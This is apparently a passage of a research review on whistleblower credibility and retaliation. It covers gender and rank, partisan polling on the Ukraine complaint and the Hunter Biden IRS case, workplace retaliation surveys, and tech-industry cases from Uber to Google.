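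Kenny and Batishcheva (2025) argue that research on whistleblowing has neglected how gender, race and class affect a person's chances of being heard. They call the resulting disadvantage "disclosure injustice", part of which is that some whistleblowers seem less credible because of who they are.

### Rank protects men more than women

Field studies of retaliation suggest that seniority mainly benefits men. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (Rehg, Miceli and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of a US military unit with 9,900 soldiers and civilian staff, of whom 3,288 replied. According to INFORMS, the society that published the study, women who had reported wrongdoing perceived more retaliation than men did. Higher rank was associated with less retaliation for men but not for women.

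Only 37 percent of respondents had observed wrongdoing in the previous year, so the comparison of whistleblowers involves far fewer than 3,288 people. It also covers one organization and relies on what people perceived.

Kundro and Rothbard, in *Does Power Protect Female Moral Objectors?*, found a similar pattern with a much larger sample. They combined survey records of 33,715 people with three experiments and concluded that power gives less protection to women who raise moral objections than to men who do. Rothbard told Knowledge at Wharton that some of the survey questions were broad and even covered retaliation for disagreeing with a management decision.

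One experiment isolated the effect of gender by changing the objector's name. Participants brainstormed ideas using the internet and then met a fictitious teammate, Kevin or Kate, who had either high or average power. The teammate refused to finish the task because looking up ideas could lead to plagiarism, and either just called this a serious moral issue or explained that plagiarism could get the platform and its workers into trouble.

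The researchers coded the participants' replies for scolding, criticism and disparagement. When the objection was purely moral, every teammate except the powerful Kevin drew extra hostility, and women were as hostile to the powerful Kate as men were. When the teammate spoke of protecting the platform, hostility fell for both men and women. This fits the theory that people resent disloyalty, because the second message presents the objection as a service to the group. But that message was also longer and gave reasons, which could have reduced hostility without any appeal to loyalty.

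Wellman and colleagues attributed hostility toward junior objectors partly to people seeing them as lacking warmth. Kundro and Rothbard found that people saw powerful women who objected as lacking self-control, for example as acting without considering the alternatives. Both explanations could be true. Wellman and colleagues did not compare male and female objectors, so the protection they found for senior people may have been an average of strong protection for men and weak protection for women.

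All these results concern how people treat an objector. A colleague may believe Kate completely about plagiarism and still tell her to grow up.

### Technical knowledge and closeness to the events

Closeness to the events should matter more for reports of past wrongdoing, and technical expertise more for warnings of future harm. Paul the bookkeeper had to be there to notice the relabeled meat, but he needed no special training. An engineer may use technical skill to predict that a bridge will collapse without ever having visited it.

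There is almost no experimental evidence on either point. Wellman and colleagues included an expert in their hotel experiment, as well as a person with formal authority. Expertise had a weaker effect than authority, in the same direction, but they left the detailed results out of the paper. The experiment is poor evidence about how people would judge a scientist who warns of a danger they cannot assess themselves, because it measured warmth and willingness to punish, not belief, and because objecting to a biased hiring task takes little technical knowledge.

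Outsiders can recognize a record of accurate reports more easily than they can recognize expertise. Kundro, Tedder-King and colleagues tested the effect of such a record on 499 adults, using only the woman's voice. Some participants learned that investigators had checked two of her earlier reports and found them accurate, while others learned that nobody had been able to check them.

| Her earlier reports | Priority rating without a witness | Priority rating with a witness |
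|---|---|---|
| Nobody could check them | 3.17 | 3.95 |
| Both were accurate | 3.95 | 4.19 |

A good record of earlier reports helped a whistleblower as much as a witness did, and having both helped only a little more. This was a single experiment about a minor dispute, and the benefit could be smaller for a claim that would cost a company millions. Most whistleblowers also have no earlier reports to point to.

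There is even less evidence on the effect of a whistleblower's closeness to the wrongdoing. In the federal survey, 63 percent of those who reported abuse were its targets, and the gap between women and men was about the same whether or not the reporter was the target. This does not show whether managers believe victims more than bystanders. Closeness could also count against a whistleblower, since an accountant who knows exactly how a company faked its invoices may have helped fake them.

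An insider may have expertise or close involvement in the matter they report, but not both, and an employer can use the gap to discredit them. Facebook responded to Frances Haugen's testimony by saying that Haugen, a former product manager, had not worked on the subjects she testified about. Nobody seems to have tested how much this kind of response damages a whistleblower who brings documents. The documents should limit the damage, though understanding them may still require expertise.

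### Professional investigators and ordinary readers

The adults who rated Michael's and Sabrina's reports played the role of investigators, but they had no training and could not ask questions. Professional investigators can do more to test a report, so they may rely less on first impressions of the whistleblower.

Anonymity hides a whistleblower's rank, gender and expertise. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020) found that investigators considered anonymous whistleblowers less credible than named ones when the whistleblower could only send a message. The difference was no longer significant when they could exchange messages, and investigators allocated similar resources to anonymous and named reports.

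*The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system* (Young, 2015) takes from Near and Miceli one reason to expect doubts about anonymous reports, which is that investigators cannot assess the whistleblower's status, integrity or motives. Investigators can make up for some of this in a conversation by asking how the whistleblower knows about the wrongdoing and where to find the records. Newspaper readers cannot question the whistleblower, so they can learn more only if a journalist has asked those questions and published the answers.

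## Party loyalty: polls and experiments on political whistleblowers

People who cannot question a whistleblower can still see which party the accusation hurts. In 2019, most Republicans wanted to reveal the identity of the official who had complained about President Trump, while most Democrats wanted to protect it. In 2023, Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to call an accusation about the investigation of President Biden's son a serious scandal. A common explanation for such reversals is partisan motivated reasoning, or judging evidence by whether it helps or hurts one's own party. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (Kim, 2025) summarizes the theory that people have feelings about their political opinions that make them want to defend those opinions, so they dismiss unwelcome information and accept welcome information uncritically.

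Researchers can test for party loyalty by describing the same disclosure to everyone and changing only the accused person's party. *Judging scandal* (Solomon, Hackathorn and Crittendon, 2019) reports two studies of an invented politician caught in a scandal. Participants thought better of the politician's character when the politician belonged to their own party.

Even that result does not prove that anyone reasoned badly. Suppose Mia belongs to a governor's party and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he takes bribes, while Tom belongs to the other party and thinks the chance is 50 percent. A whistleblower then produces a memo that is three times as likely to exist if the governor is guilty as if he is innocent. If both weigh the memo correctly, Mia's estimate rises to 25 percent and Tom's to 75 percent. They now disagree more, although they gave the memo the same weight. Mia would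 be engaging in motivated reasoning if she gave the memo less weight than she would give an equally good memo about a governor from Tom's party.

### Experiments on news audiences

One way around this problem is to ask about standards that should not depend on who is accused. In *Same Scandal, Different Standards* (2021), Duncan, Perryman and Shaughnessy tested what 591 people considered fair journalism in a story about a whistleblower scandal. They varied the target of the accusation, the news organization that published it and how much the editors explained their decisions. Participants' views on which details journalists should reveal depended on how the participants' ideology related to the publisher and the target.

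This is better evidence of a double standard than a difference in belief would be. Still, people find accusations against their own side more surprising, and a reader could reasonably want more detail about a surprising accusation. The experiment measured what readers expected of journalists, not whether they believed the whistleblower or thought the whistleblower honest.

Only 239 of the 591 participants passed checks of whether they had noticed what the researchers varied. Among them, those who saw a longer editor's note wanted journalists to reveal more (an average of 3.14, versus 2.45 for a short note). Explaining why a whistleblower must stay anonymous may therefore draw attention to what the story leaves out. Neither the publisher nor the target had an effect on its own in this group, but a partisan double standard would appear in the combined effect of target and ideology.

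*Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure* describes an online experiment with a single news story whose source was either an official or a whistleblower, and either a man or a woman. Conservatives trusted the whistleblower more, while liberals trusted the official more. Participants found women more trustworthy than men in nearly all versions of the story, unlike the participants who judged unsupported reports of workplace abuse. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

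The liberals' answers resemble the usual pattern. *Audience perceptions of government documents as news sources* (Sparks and Wagner, 2025) reports two experiments in which people considered messages more credible when they came from government and elite sources. The conservatives may have distrusted officials in general or only the government of the day, but the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not vary which party the story hurt. The polls on Ukraine do rule out the idea that conservatives trust whistleblowers whatever the accusation.

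### The complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine

On July 25, 2019, Trump asked Ukraine's president for a "favor", which included investigating Joe Biden and his son Hunter. In August, someone in the US intelligence agencies filed a complaint about this with the agencies' inspector general, but the Director of National Intelligence initially withheld it from Congress. The whistleblower remained officially anonymous, so the public knew very little about them except whom they had accused.

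From September 28 to October 1, Economist/YouGov (2019) asked 1,500 adult citizens which words they would use to describe the whistleblower and which they would "definitely not use".

| Word | Would use (%) | Would definitely not use (%) | No opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honorable | 34 | 20 | 46 |
| Patriot | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Hero | 23 | 21 | 56 |
| Dishonest | 23 | 23 | 54 |
| Traitor | 19 | 31 | 50 |
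| Partisan | 19 | 12 | 69 |

About half the respondents had no opinion on most of the words, which a forced-choice question would have hidden. Overall, 41 percent had a favorable view of the whistleblower and 31 percent an unfavorable one. Republicans were more hostile, but YouGov reports that only 36 percent of them would use the word "traitor", even though they could pick as many words as they liked.

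Few Republicans praised the whistleblower either. PredictWise's *Impeachment* reports that likely voters polled in late October considered the whistleblower a patriot by 41 to 26 percent, but only 17 percent of Republicans did.

Party differences were largest over the whistleblower's anonymity. A poll of 1,124 adults from November 11 to 15 asked whether the whistleblower's identity should remain protected or become public. According to Michigan Public's *Poll* (2019), 83 percent of Democrats chose protection and 78 percent of Republicans chose disclosure. Ten months later, also 78 percent of Republicans told Marist they wanted stronger legal protection for federal employees who report fraud. Some Republicans may have thought it fair for an accused person to know the accuser, but that argument applies equally when the accused is a Democrat.

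Republicans were less hostile to the complaint procedure than to the person who used it. Monmouth University Poll's *Impeachment Support Up Slightly but Trump Job Rating Steady* (2019), a survey of 1,161 adults from September 23 to 29, found that 46 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats thought it was not appropriate to withhold the complaint from Congress. Only 12 percent of all respondents wanted an exception to the reporting rules for complaints about a president. Even if all of them were Republicans, they would be less than half of the Republicans in the sample.

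WYSU (2019) reported that in late September, three quarters of Americans, including most Republicans, thought the whistleblower should testify before Congress. This was not evidence that they supported the whistleblower. Democrats might have hoped that testimony would strengthen the case against Trump, and Republicans might have hoped that questioning would weaken it.

On October 1 and 2, 68 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans told Ipsos (2019) that they were very or somewhat familiar with the complaint, so ignorance on one side cannot explain the division. But they disagreed about what had happened. In the Monmouth poll, 85 percent of Democrats but only 40 percent of Republicans thought Trump had probably mentioned investigating the Bidens during the call. The White House's own record of the call, released on September 25 while the poll was under way, showed that he had mentioned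 it.

### The tax agents in the Hunter Biden case

The 2023 case reversed the parties' positions. Two employees of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, said that Justice Department officials had slowed or impeded an investigation of Hunter Biden for unpaid taxes. Gary Shapley, who had supervised the case, and Joseph Ziegler, who had worked on it, testified to a House committee on July 19. Lucas (2023), in *4 Key Takeaways From IRS Whistleblowers' Insights on Impeded Hunter Biden Probe*, wrote that Republicans tried to draw out as many details as possible, while Democrats seemed to try to disparage the two men and change the subject to Trump. A Republican congressman posted the article on his website.

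Some Democrats rejected the accusation without attacking the whistleblowers. Representative Daniel Goldman called them "good-faith actors" who had misunderstood third-hand information, according to Raasch (2023) in *'Waste of time'*.

The main polls on the case were about the accusation and the investigation, not about what people thought of the two men. On April 20, 23 and 24, before the hearing, Rasmussen Reports told 909 likely voters that an IRS agent had claimed "preferential treatment and politics" had hindered the investigation, then asked how serious a scandal the accusation was. In August, pollsters asked whether the Justice Department's investigation was fair, and YouGov (2023) published the results.

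| Case and dates | Pollster or report | Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, September 23–29, 2019 | Monmouth University Poll | Withholding the complaint was not appropriate | 85 | 46 |
| Ukraine, September 23–29, 2019 | Monmouth University Poll | Trump probably mentioned investigating the Bidens | 85 | 40 |
| Ukraine, November 11–15, 2019 | Michigan Public | Protect or reveal the whistleblower's identity | 83 (protect) | 78 (reveal) |
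| Hunter Biden, April 20 and 23–24, 2023 | Washington Examiner's *Most say Hunter Biden scandal serious, but won't prompt impeachment* | The accusation is a serious scandal | 53 | 82 |
| Hunter Biden, August 19–22, 2023 | YouGov | The investigation is fair / unfair | 50 / 11 | 32 / 37 |

In both cases, people were less receptive when the accusation could hurt their own party. The smaller gap in the Hunter Biden case does not show that Democrats were less partisan than Republicans, because the accusations differed. The complaint about Ukraine accused the president himself and led to an impeachment inquiry, while the tax agents' accusation concerned the treatment of a president's son. A Democrat could also call an accusation of preferential treatment serious without believing it was true.

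The question about fairness is harder to interpret, because someone who called the investigation unfair might have thought prosecutors were too lenient with Hunter Biden or too harsh. Nearly a third of Republicans called it fair, which is hard to explain unless many of them had not heard the tax agents' account or did not accept it.

A July 2023 poll by the polling company TIPP asked more directly about belief, but about a different accusation. It asked how likely it was that "government whistleblowers" were right that Biden and his family had received up to $30 million from sources connected to foreign governments. Power Line's *New Poll* (2023) reports that 39 percent of Democrats thought this likely and 42 percent unlikely. The blog took the answers to mean that Biden had accepted bribes, but the question did not mention bribes and covered the whole family. A Democrat could have said "likely"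 while thinking only of Hunter Biden's business income. The result still shows that many Democrats were willing to believe damaging claims about a Democratic president's family.

People who followed the Hunter Biden case were more partisan about it. In September 2023, 88 percent of Republicans who were paying at least some attention thought the Justice Department's investigation was biased, compared with 60 percent of other Republicans, according to AP-NORC's *Half the public lacks confidence* (2023). Among Democrats, 42 percent of those who were paying attention thought the department was acting fairly, compared with 24 percent of the rest. News coverage may have pushed the parties apart, but strong partisans are also more likely to follow political news.

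*Donald Trump and Hunter Biden convictions shed light on the mental gymnastics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of criminal convictions in the same two families, in which voters put more mental effort into defending politicians from their own party and finding fault with those from the other. Party loyalty affected whether they saw the proceedings as legitimate or politically motivated. People who suspect courts of political motives will probably suspect whistleblowers too, since whistleblowers have no jury or rules of evidence to point to.

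### Critics from the leader's own party

An accuser from the accused leader's own party should be harder to dismiss as a political enemy. *How Do Partisans Navigate Elite Intra-group Dissent?* (Filindra and Harbridge-Yong, 2020) reports three online experiments that tested this idea. Participants read about a leader who had broken a democratic norm. Some read about an invented governor from their own party, and others about a premier in Australia, where American party loyalty should not matter. The third experiment included only Republicans, some of whom read about Trump.

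In the first and third experiments, the leader pardoned a party insider convicted of breaking campaign finance laws. The pardon was legal but ethically doubtful. In the second, the leader ordered police to investigate the private lives and finances of judges who had ruled against him. Participants rated the leader and then learned that the party's leader in the legislature had either defended or criticized the action. In the story about Trump, this was Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate. Participants then rated the first leader again, along with the defender or critic.

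When someone within the party criticized its leader, participants tended to rally around the leader, except after the most serious violations. They usually considered the criticism appropriate, but rewarded the critic only when the violation was serious. They could therefore approve of the criticism without thinking more of the critic, much as some Americans welcomed the effects of Snowden's leak without approving of what he did.

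Filindra and Harbridge-Yong explain this with social identity theory, which holds that people favor their own groups because membership is part of how they see themselves. A leader represents the group, so criticism of the leader can feel like criticism of every member. On this view, a critic inside the group may seem as deviant as the leader who broke the norm.

McConnell and the invented legislators were critics, not whistleblowers. Participants already knew what the leader had done, so the critics gave them an opinion but no new facts. A party employee with secret documents might have more influence, because documents can change what people believe. But the employee would lack a party leader's status, and Wellman and colleagues found that people were more hostile to junior objectors than to senior ones.

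### When a disclosure becomes partisan

A disclosure is most likely to divide the parties when it implicates a party's leader. Snowden's leak implicated neither party in particular, and Republicans and Democrats judged it almost identically. The Ukraine complaint was about President Trump, whose removal from office would have been a victory for the Democrats. The tax agents' accusation fell between these cases because it concerned Hunter Biden and officials in his father's administration.

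Who takes up the disclosure first also matters. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2026) randomly assigned people to argue for or against a claim. The assignment affected people's beliefs more when they learned it before seeing the information rather than after, perhaps because they paid attention to whatever helped their side. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than people think and may arise mainly when people are preparing to argue.

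If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, a whistleblower does better when people hear the evidence before politicians tell them which side to take. There is a hint of this in the Monmouth poll, where the share of Americans who thought it appropriate for a president to make such a request rose from 13 to 26 percent during the week of interviews. Patrick Murray, who directs the polling institute, attributed the change to people adopting their party's talking points as the story spread. The size of the change is uncertain because the pollsters did not draw a separate representative sample for each part of the week.

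Strong proof can overcome much of the effect of party loyalty. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) studied Partygate, the British scandal over gatherings at government offices during COVID-19 lockdowns. A video came out unexpectedly during a nationally representative survey, so Onishi could compare people who answered before and after its release. Even supporters of the governing party viewed it less favorably after the release, thought worse of its handling of the pandemic and were less likely to say they would vote for it. Supporters of the opposing party changed little, probably because their opinion of the governing party was already so low.

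Onishi argues that partisans are less likely to defend their side when the misconduct is severe, the evidence is clear, and the party is clearly responsible. Mia and Tom's case shows why this could happen even if partisans start with very different beliefs. If the memo were 100 times as likely to exist under a guilty governor as under an innocent one, Mia's estimate of guilt would rise from 10 to 92 percent and Tom's from 50 to 99 percent. The gap would shrink from 40 points to 7. With weak evidence, their final estimates would depend mostly on their earlier opinions of the parties.

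The record of Trump's call only partly met Onishi's conditions. It showed what Trump had said and left no doubt about who was responsible, but Republicans disagreed about whether the request was wrong. In the Monmouth poll, 43 percent called such a request appropriate and 31 percent did not. Republicans who had heard a lot about the matter were more likely than Republicans overall to accept that Trump had mentioned the Bidens (50 versus 40 percent), but also more likely to deny that he had made promises or applied pressure (45 versus 35 percent). Some of them seem to have accepted that he mentioned the Bidens while rejecting the accusation based on it.

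The tax agents had less to show the public. Two more IRS officials supported their claim that David Weiss, the lead prosecutor, lacked the authority to decide on charges, according to The New York Sun's *More IRS Agents Corroborate Report*. Weiss and Attorney General Merrick Garland denied it. People had to decide which officials to trust, and party loyalty could easily influence that choice.

Onishi measured opinions about the accused party, so the study cannot show whether better proof also makes partisans like the whistleblower more. Filindra and Harbridge-Yong's participants gave critics credit only for objecting to serious violations. This suggests that proof helps the whistleblower's reputation mainly when it shows something the accused party's supporters consider seriously wrong.

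## Workplace studies of how colleagues treat whistleblowers

Colleagues can stop speaking to a whistleblower and managers can withhold a promotion, while most people who dislike a whistleblower in the news can do little about it. Between about a fifth and four fifths of people who reported wrongdoing at work say they suffered for it, depending on what the survey counts. Managers seem to do more harm than peers, and experiments suggest that peers are most hostile when an objector makes the peers' own conduct look bad.

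### How often whistleblowers suffer retaliation

Under the law that protects US federal employees, retaliation means a "personnel action", such as a demotion, a transfer, a poor appraisal or an order to undergo psychiatric testing. Other unpleasantness is legal, according to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), so coworkers who stop eating lunch with a whistleblower do not break that law. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) defines retaliation much more broadly, to include threats, omissions and other negative treatment in response to the disclosure, even if directed at the whistleblower's family or associates. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American organization that surveys employees about misconduct, counts as retaliation any "inappropriate negative action or behavior" that results from a report.

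The surveys also cover different groups. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024) covers 2,845 US employees of for-profit companies. Of these, 46 percent had seen misconduct and 64 percent of those had reported it, so the retaliation rate is based on roughly 840 people. The most detailed questions in the 2010 federal survey went to employees who had been identified as the source of a report. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) instead gives a rate for all federal employees, most of whom had probably never reported anything.

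*Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) describes a survey of 17,778 people in 46 organizations in Australia and New Zealand, 5,055 of whom had reported wrongdoing. The consultancy PKF's web page *Whistleblowing in the boardroom* and a newsletter from IBAC, the anti-corruption agency of Victoria, Australia, give some of the results. HR Magazine's *Half of whistleblowers treated differently after speaking out* reports research on Britain by the law firm Slater and Gordon.

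| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, 2022–23 | US for-profit employees who had reported misconduct | Perceived retaliation | 49 |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | Federal employees known to be the source of a report | Reprisal or threat of reprisal by management | 36 |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | Federal employees known to be the source of a report | Actual reprisal | 22 |
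| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2021 | All federal employees | Saw or experienced retaliation for whistleblowing | 6.5 |
| Australia and New Zealand, from PKF | People who had reported wrongdoing | Bad treatment by management or colleagues | 42 |
| Australia and New Zealand, from IBAC | Public employees who had reported wrongdoing | Any negative repercussion | 81 |
| Britain, from HR Magazine | Whistleblowers | Different treatment at work | 51 |

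Within a single study, a broader definition of mistreatment can double the rate. In IBAC's results, 41 percent of public employees who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues treated them badly, but 81 percent suffered some repercussion. The wider category presumably includes unintended harm, such as stress.

All these rates could be too low, because surveys of current employees tend to miss people who lost their jobs. The organizations in the Australian and New Zealand survey were also unusual. Brown warns that most of them were already strongly committed to handling reports well.

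Whistleblowers in famous cases report much worse treatment. Dungan and colleagues cite an analysis of American corporate frauds from 1996 to 2004. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Employees named in accounts of large frauds are hardly typical whistleblowers, and the figure is based on allegations.

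It is unclear whether retaliation is becoming more common. PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey* reported that the American rate had doubled. ECI then gave a rate of 79 percent for 2020, after changing its question, but its 2024 report gives 66 percent for the same year. Skip Lowney, a researcher at ECI, thought employees had also come to object to behavior they would have accepted five years earlier, which would explain part of the rise.

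The Australian trend is also unclear. The Crime and Corruption Commission (2007) reported that 22 percent of whistleblowers in an earlier national study had been treated badly by management or coworkers. That is about half the later rate, yet IBAC describes little change over the decade, so the two percentages probably measure slightly different things.

The federal surveys allow a better comparison because they asked the same question about reprisals and threats in 1992 and 2010. The rate barely changed, from 36.9 to 36.2 percent. PEER's *Whistleblowing Surges as Avenues for Relief Dwindle* (2025), a press release from an advocacy group, described a surge in federal employees' complaints of retaliation. Disclosures also surged, so the risk to each whistleblower may not have changed.

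### Punishment by managers and ostracism by peers

In most of these surveys, whistleblowers report bad treatment by managers more often than by peers. In 2010, 29 percent of known federal whistleblowers said their supervisor was unhappy with them for reporting, 28 percent said the same of someone higher up, and 18 percent said it of coworkers. A typical employee has one supervisor and several coworkers, so the difference per person is larger. According to PKF, management was also the main source of bad treatment in Australia and New Zealand.

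The 2021 federal survey asked people who had perceived retaliation for whistleblowing to say who was responsible. Fifty-eight percent named managers, 42 percent supervisors, 39 percent executives and 19 percent coworkers. The figure for coworkers is probably too low, because the question was shown only to people who had already said that an official retaliated. Nearly a third named three or more roles, which suggests that coworkers sometimes join in retaliation that a manager started.

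Peers account for more of the retaliation in ECI's survey of companies. The most common form was being ignored by other employees (25 percent), followed by being ignored by a supervisor and receiving unfavorable assignments (24 percent each). Verbal abuse by other employees (23 percent) was more common than exclusion by a supervisor from decisions or work (21 percent). The report does not state whether these are percentages of everyone who reported misconduct or only of those who perceived retaliation.

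Ostracism is common, perhaps because it takes little effort and is hard to prove. About 400 federal employees said in 2010 that they had experienced or faced a reprisal in the past year. Of these, 64 percent said coworkers or managers had shunned them, compared with 50 percent who received a poor appraisal and 39 percent who lost a promotion. The question did not separate coworkers from managers, but the British figures do. In those, 27 percent of whistleblowers said colleagues would not talk to them, 30 percent said their boss constantly criticized them, and only 7 percent received praise.

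Physical distance from colleagues does not reliably protect whistleblowers. In ECI's survey, 42 percent of remote employees who had reported misconduct perceived retaliation, compared with 46 percent of those at their employer's site and 74 percent of those who worked at clients' offices or changing sites. The last figure is based on only about 110 people.

Retaliation also depends on whom the employee tells and whom they accuse. In older figures from ECI, 17 percent of employees who first told their own supervisor suffered retaliation, compared with 27 percent who first went to higher management and 40 percent who first used a hotline. The supervisor may resent an employee who went over their head, or may be the person the employee accused. Retaliation affected 12 percent of employees who reported to one place and 80 percent of those who reported to six. Some employees probably kept reporting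 because their first report had brought retaliation.

Retaliation was 2.6 times as likely when whistleblowers accused a senior leader of abuse, harassment or discrimination as when they accused someone outside management. This looks more like powerful people defending themselves than like a general dislike of informers.

These surveys do not measure whether colleagues believed the report. Retaliation is not evidence of disbelief, since a manager who knows an accusation is true has the most to fear from it. According to ECI, retaliation was about a third less common where the employer disciplined people for confirmed violations. The discipline may have convinced colleagues who doubted the report, or it may only have removed the person most likely to retaliate.

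### Why colleagues may resent a whistleblower

Colleagues can lose from a report in ways that strangers do not. If Paul reports that his employer relabels meat, and the resulting newspaper story closes the company, the warehouse staff lose their jobs. Some of them may also have changed the labels themselves, or known for years and kept quiet. Even if Paul accuses none of them, his report shows that someone in their position could have spoken up.

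Psychologists call the resulting hostility do-gooder derogation, which means disparaging people who act on moral grounds because their example feels like a reproach. Minson and Monin introduced the idea in *Do-gooder derogation* (2012). They asked meat eaters for words they associated with vegetarians, and 47 percent gave at least some negative ones. The words were more negative among people who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior. In a second study, meat eaters rated vegetarians lower if they had first imagined how vegetarians would judge them.

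*The rejection of moral rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports an earlier set of experiments that comes closer to the workplace. In one, participants who had made a speech against their own beliefs disliked a person who refused on principle to make it, while observers who had not made the speech preferred the person who refused to one who obeyed. In another, people who had taken part in a racist task disliked someone who refused to do it, but observers did not.

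Nobody in these experiments lost money or a job because of the person who refused, so lost income cannot explain the dislike. A third experiment suggested that participants disliked the objector because they expected the objector to look down on them. In a fourth, the dislike disappeared when participants had first described a trait or value important to them, perhaps because this made them more secure about their own character.

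The same resentment may explain some of the hostility toward junior objectors in Wellman and colleagues' experiments. But refusing a task is not whistleblowing. Besides setting an example, Paul exposes his colleagues to punishment, which could make them dislike him even if they felt no guilt.

### Close-knit groups

A company also contains smaller groups, and a report can protect one group at another's expense. *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (Bergemann and Aven, 2023) used the 2010 survey to examine 2,901 federal employees who knew of wrongdoing by another government employee. Of these, 54 percent had reported it to someone with authority to act. The study measured group cohesion by how strongly each employee agreed that "a spirit of cooperation and teamwork" existed in their work unit.

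| Where the wrongdoer worked | Reported it, least cohesive groups (%) | Reported it, most cohesive groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In the employee's own workgroup | 61 | 48 |
| Outside the workgroup | 42 | 59 |

Employees in more cohesive teams thus reported teammates less and everyone else more. Bergemann and Aven attribute the first result to loyalty, which opposes fairness in Waytz and colleagues' theory. They attribute the second to safety, since an employee who accuses an outsider can expect a close team to vouch for them and object to any retaliation. The survey did not measure that support, so close teams may instead be more suspicious of outsiders.

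The survey asked about team spirit after the wrongdoing, so reporting a teammate could itself have damaged it. Bergemann and Aven checked for this by excluding whistleblowers who described any reaction from coworkers or managers, and separately by keeping only those who had stayed anonymous. The pattern held in both tests. It also appeared when 33,755 employees said whom they would report in a hypothetical case, but the effect was tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations for each step on the five-point cohesion scale.

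A vignette experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers recruited full-time workers online and randomly assigned them to imagine a close or a divided team, and then misconduct by someone inside or outside it. The 294 who correctly remembered where the wrongdoer worked rated how likely they were to report it. Imagining a close team made people less willing to report a teammate (p < .001) and more willing to report an outsider (p = .025).

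All three tests measured reporting or willingness to report, so they do not show what colleagues think of whistleblowers. They do suggest that a member of a close team probably has more support when reporting another department than when reporting the team itself. Divided teams have a high rate of internal reporting, but colleagues who know about the quarrels may attribute even an accurate report to a grudge.

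### Whether colleagues are harsher than strangers

More than four in five people in Britain and Australia support whistleblowers in general, while 40 to 50 percent of whistleblowers in several surveys describe bad treatment at work. The workplace figure includes any whistleblower who met at least one hostile person, whereas polls measure how many people are hostile, so the two figures don't show that colleagues are much harsher than the public.

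Six percent of the British public favored punishing people who reveal inside information. If a whistleblower's 20 coworkers held that view at the same rate, there would be a 71 percent chance (1 − 0.94^20) that at least one of them wanted to punish the whistleblower. Not everyone acts on such a view, but a retaliation rate of 49 percent is compatible with workplaces in which nearly everyone is friendly. A few managers could account for much of the retaliation, since managers have more power and often more to lose.

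Comparing experiments has similar problems. Participants who played the public in Butler and colleagues' laboratory study and those who imagined being co-workers in Sommerfeldt's study answered different questions about different stories. The German hospital experiments included no outsiders.

The experiments on moral rebels are more useful because participants and observers judged the same kind of refusal, and the results support a real difference between the two groups. Pacilli and colleagues found a separate difference between people who cared about the group that the whistleblower exposed and people who did not. An innocent colleague may therefore resent a whistleblower out of attachment to the company, and a guilty one may do so without caring about the company.

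Neither finding shows that closeness to a whistleblower is enough to cause hostility. Darby said his unit supported him. His critics at home had taken no part in the abuse, but they may have cared a great deal about the Army.

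## Cases from social media and technology companies, 2017 to 2023

Between 2017 and 2022, six people who had worked for technology companies became famous for what they disclosed. The most useful polls concern Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research in 2021. They suggest that many Americans heard her and most believed her, but they do not suggest that she changed many people's opinion of Facebook.

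### From Uber to Twitter

Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post about the company in February 2017. She wrote that a manager had propositioned her over the company's chat system on her first day on his team, and that human resources had excused him as a high performer. She had kept screenshots but did not publish them. Uber hired a former US attorney general to investigate. That June it dismissed more than 20 employees, and its chief executive resigned. The press mostly admired Fowler, and opinion did not split along party lines. She said strangers were asking her friends for damaging personal information about her, and Uber denied any involvement.

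In March 2018 Christopher Wylie told *The Observer* and *The New York Times* that his former employer, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, had used data taken from Facebook users without their consent. Facebook put the number of users at up to 87 million. Wylie had helped build what he exposed, so he would fail Richardson and McGlynn's test for a heroic whistleblower. He had company documents and gave evidence to British authorities and to lawmakers in Britain and the United States. Facebook suspended his account. The consultancy had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, yet senators from both parties questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the data. Britain's data regulator later found that the consultancy had mostly used common methods, which suggested that its power over voters had been exaggerated, although Wylie was right about the data.

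Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, found that governments and politicians in countries such as Honduras and Azerbaijan were using fake accounts or pages to mislead their own citizens. She pressed managers to act, and Facebook fired her in 2020, citing poor performance. She turned down a $64,000 severance payment that would have limited what she could say. BuzzFeed News obtained the farewell memo she had written for colleagues, and in 2021 she took her evidence to *The Guardian*. Coverage was respectful, but neither American party gave her case much attention.

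Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics at Google, lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest, and Democratic members of Congress demanded an explanation. Google's head of AI said the paper ignored relevant research. The paper contained arguments rather than company secrets, so Gebru fits the definition of a whistleblower only loosely. Her case is still the closest of the six to those of AI employees who have spoken out since 2024.

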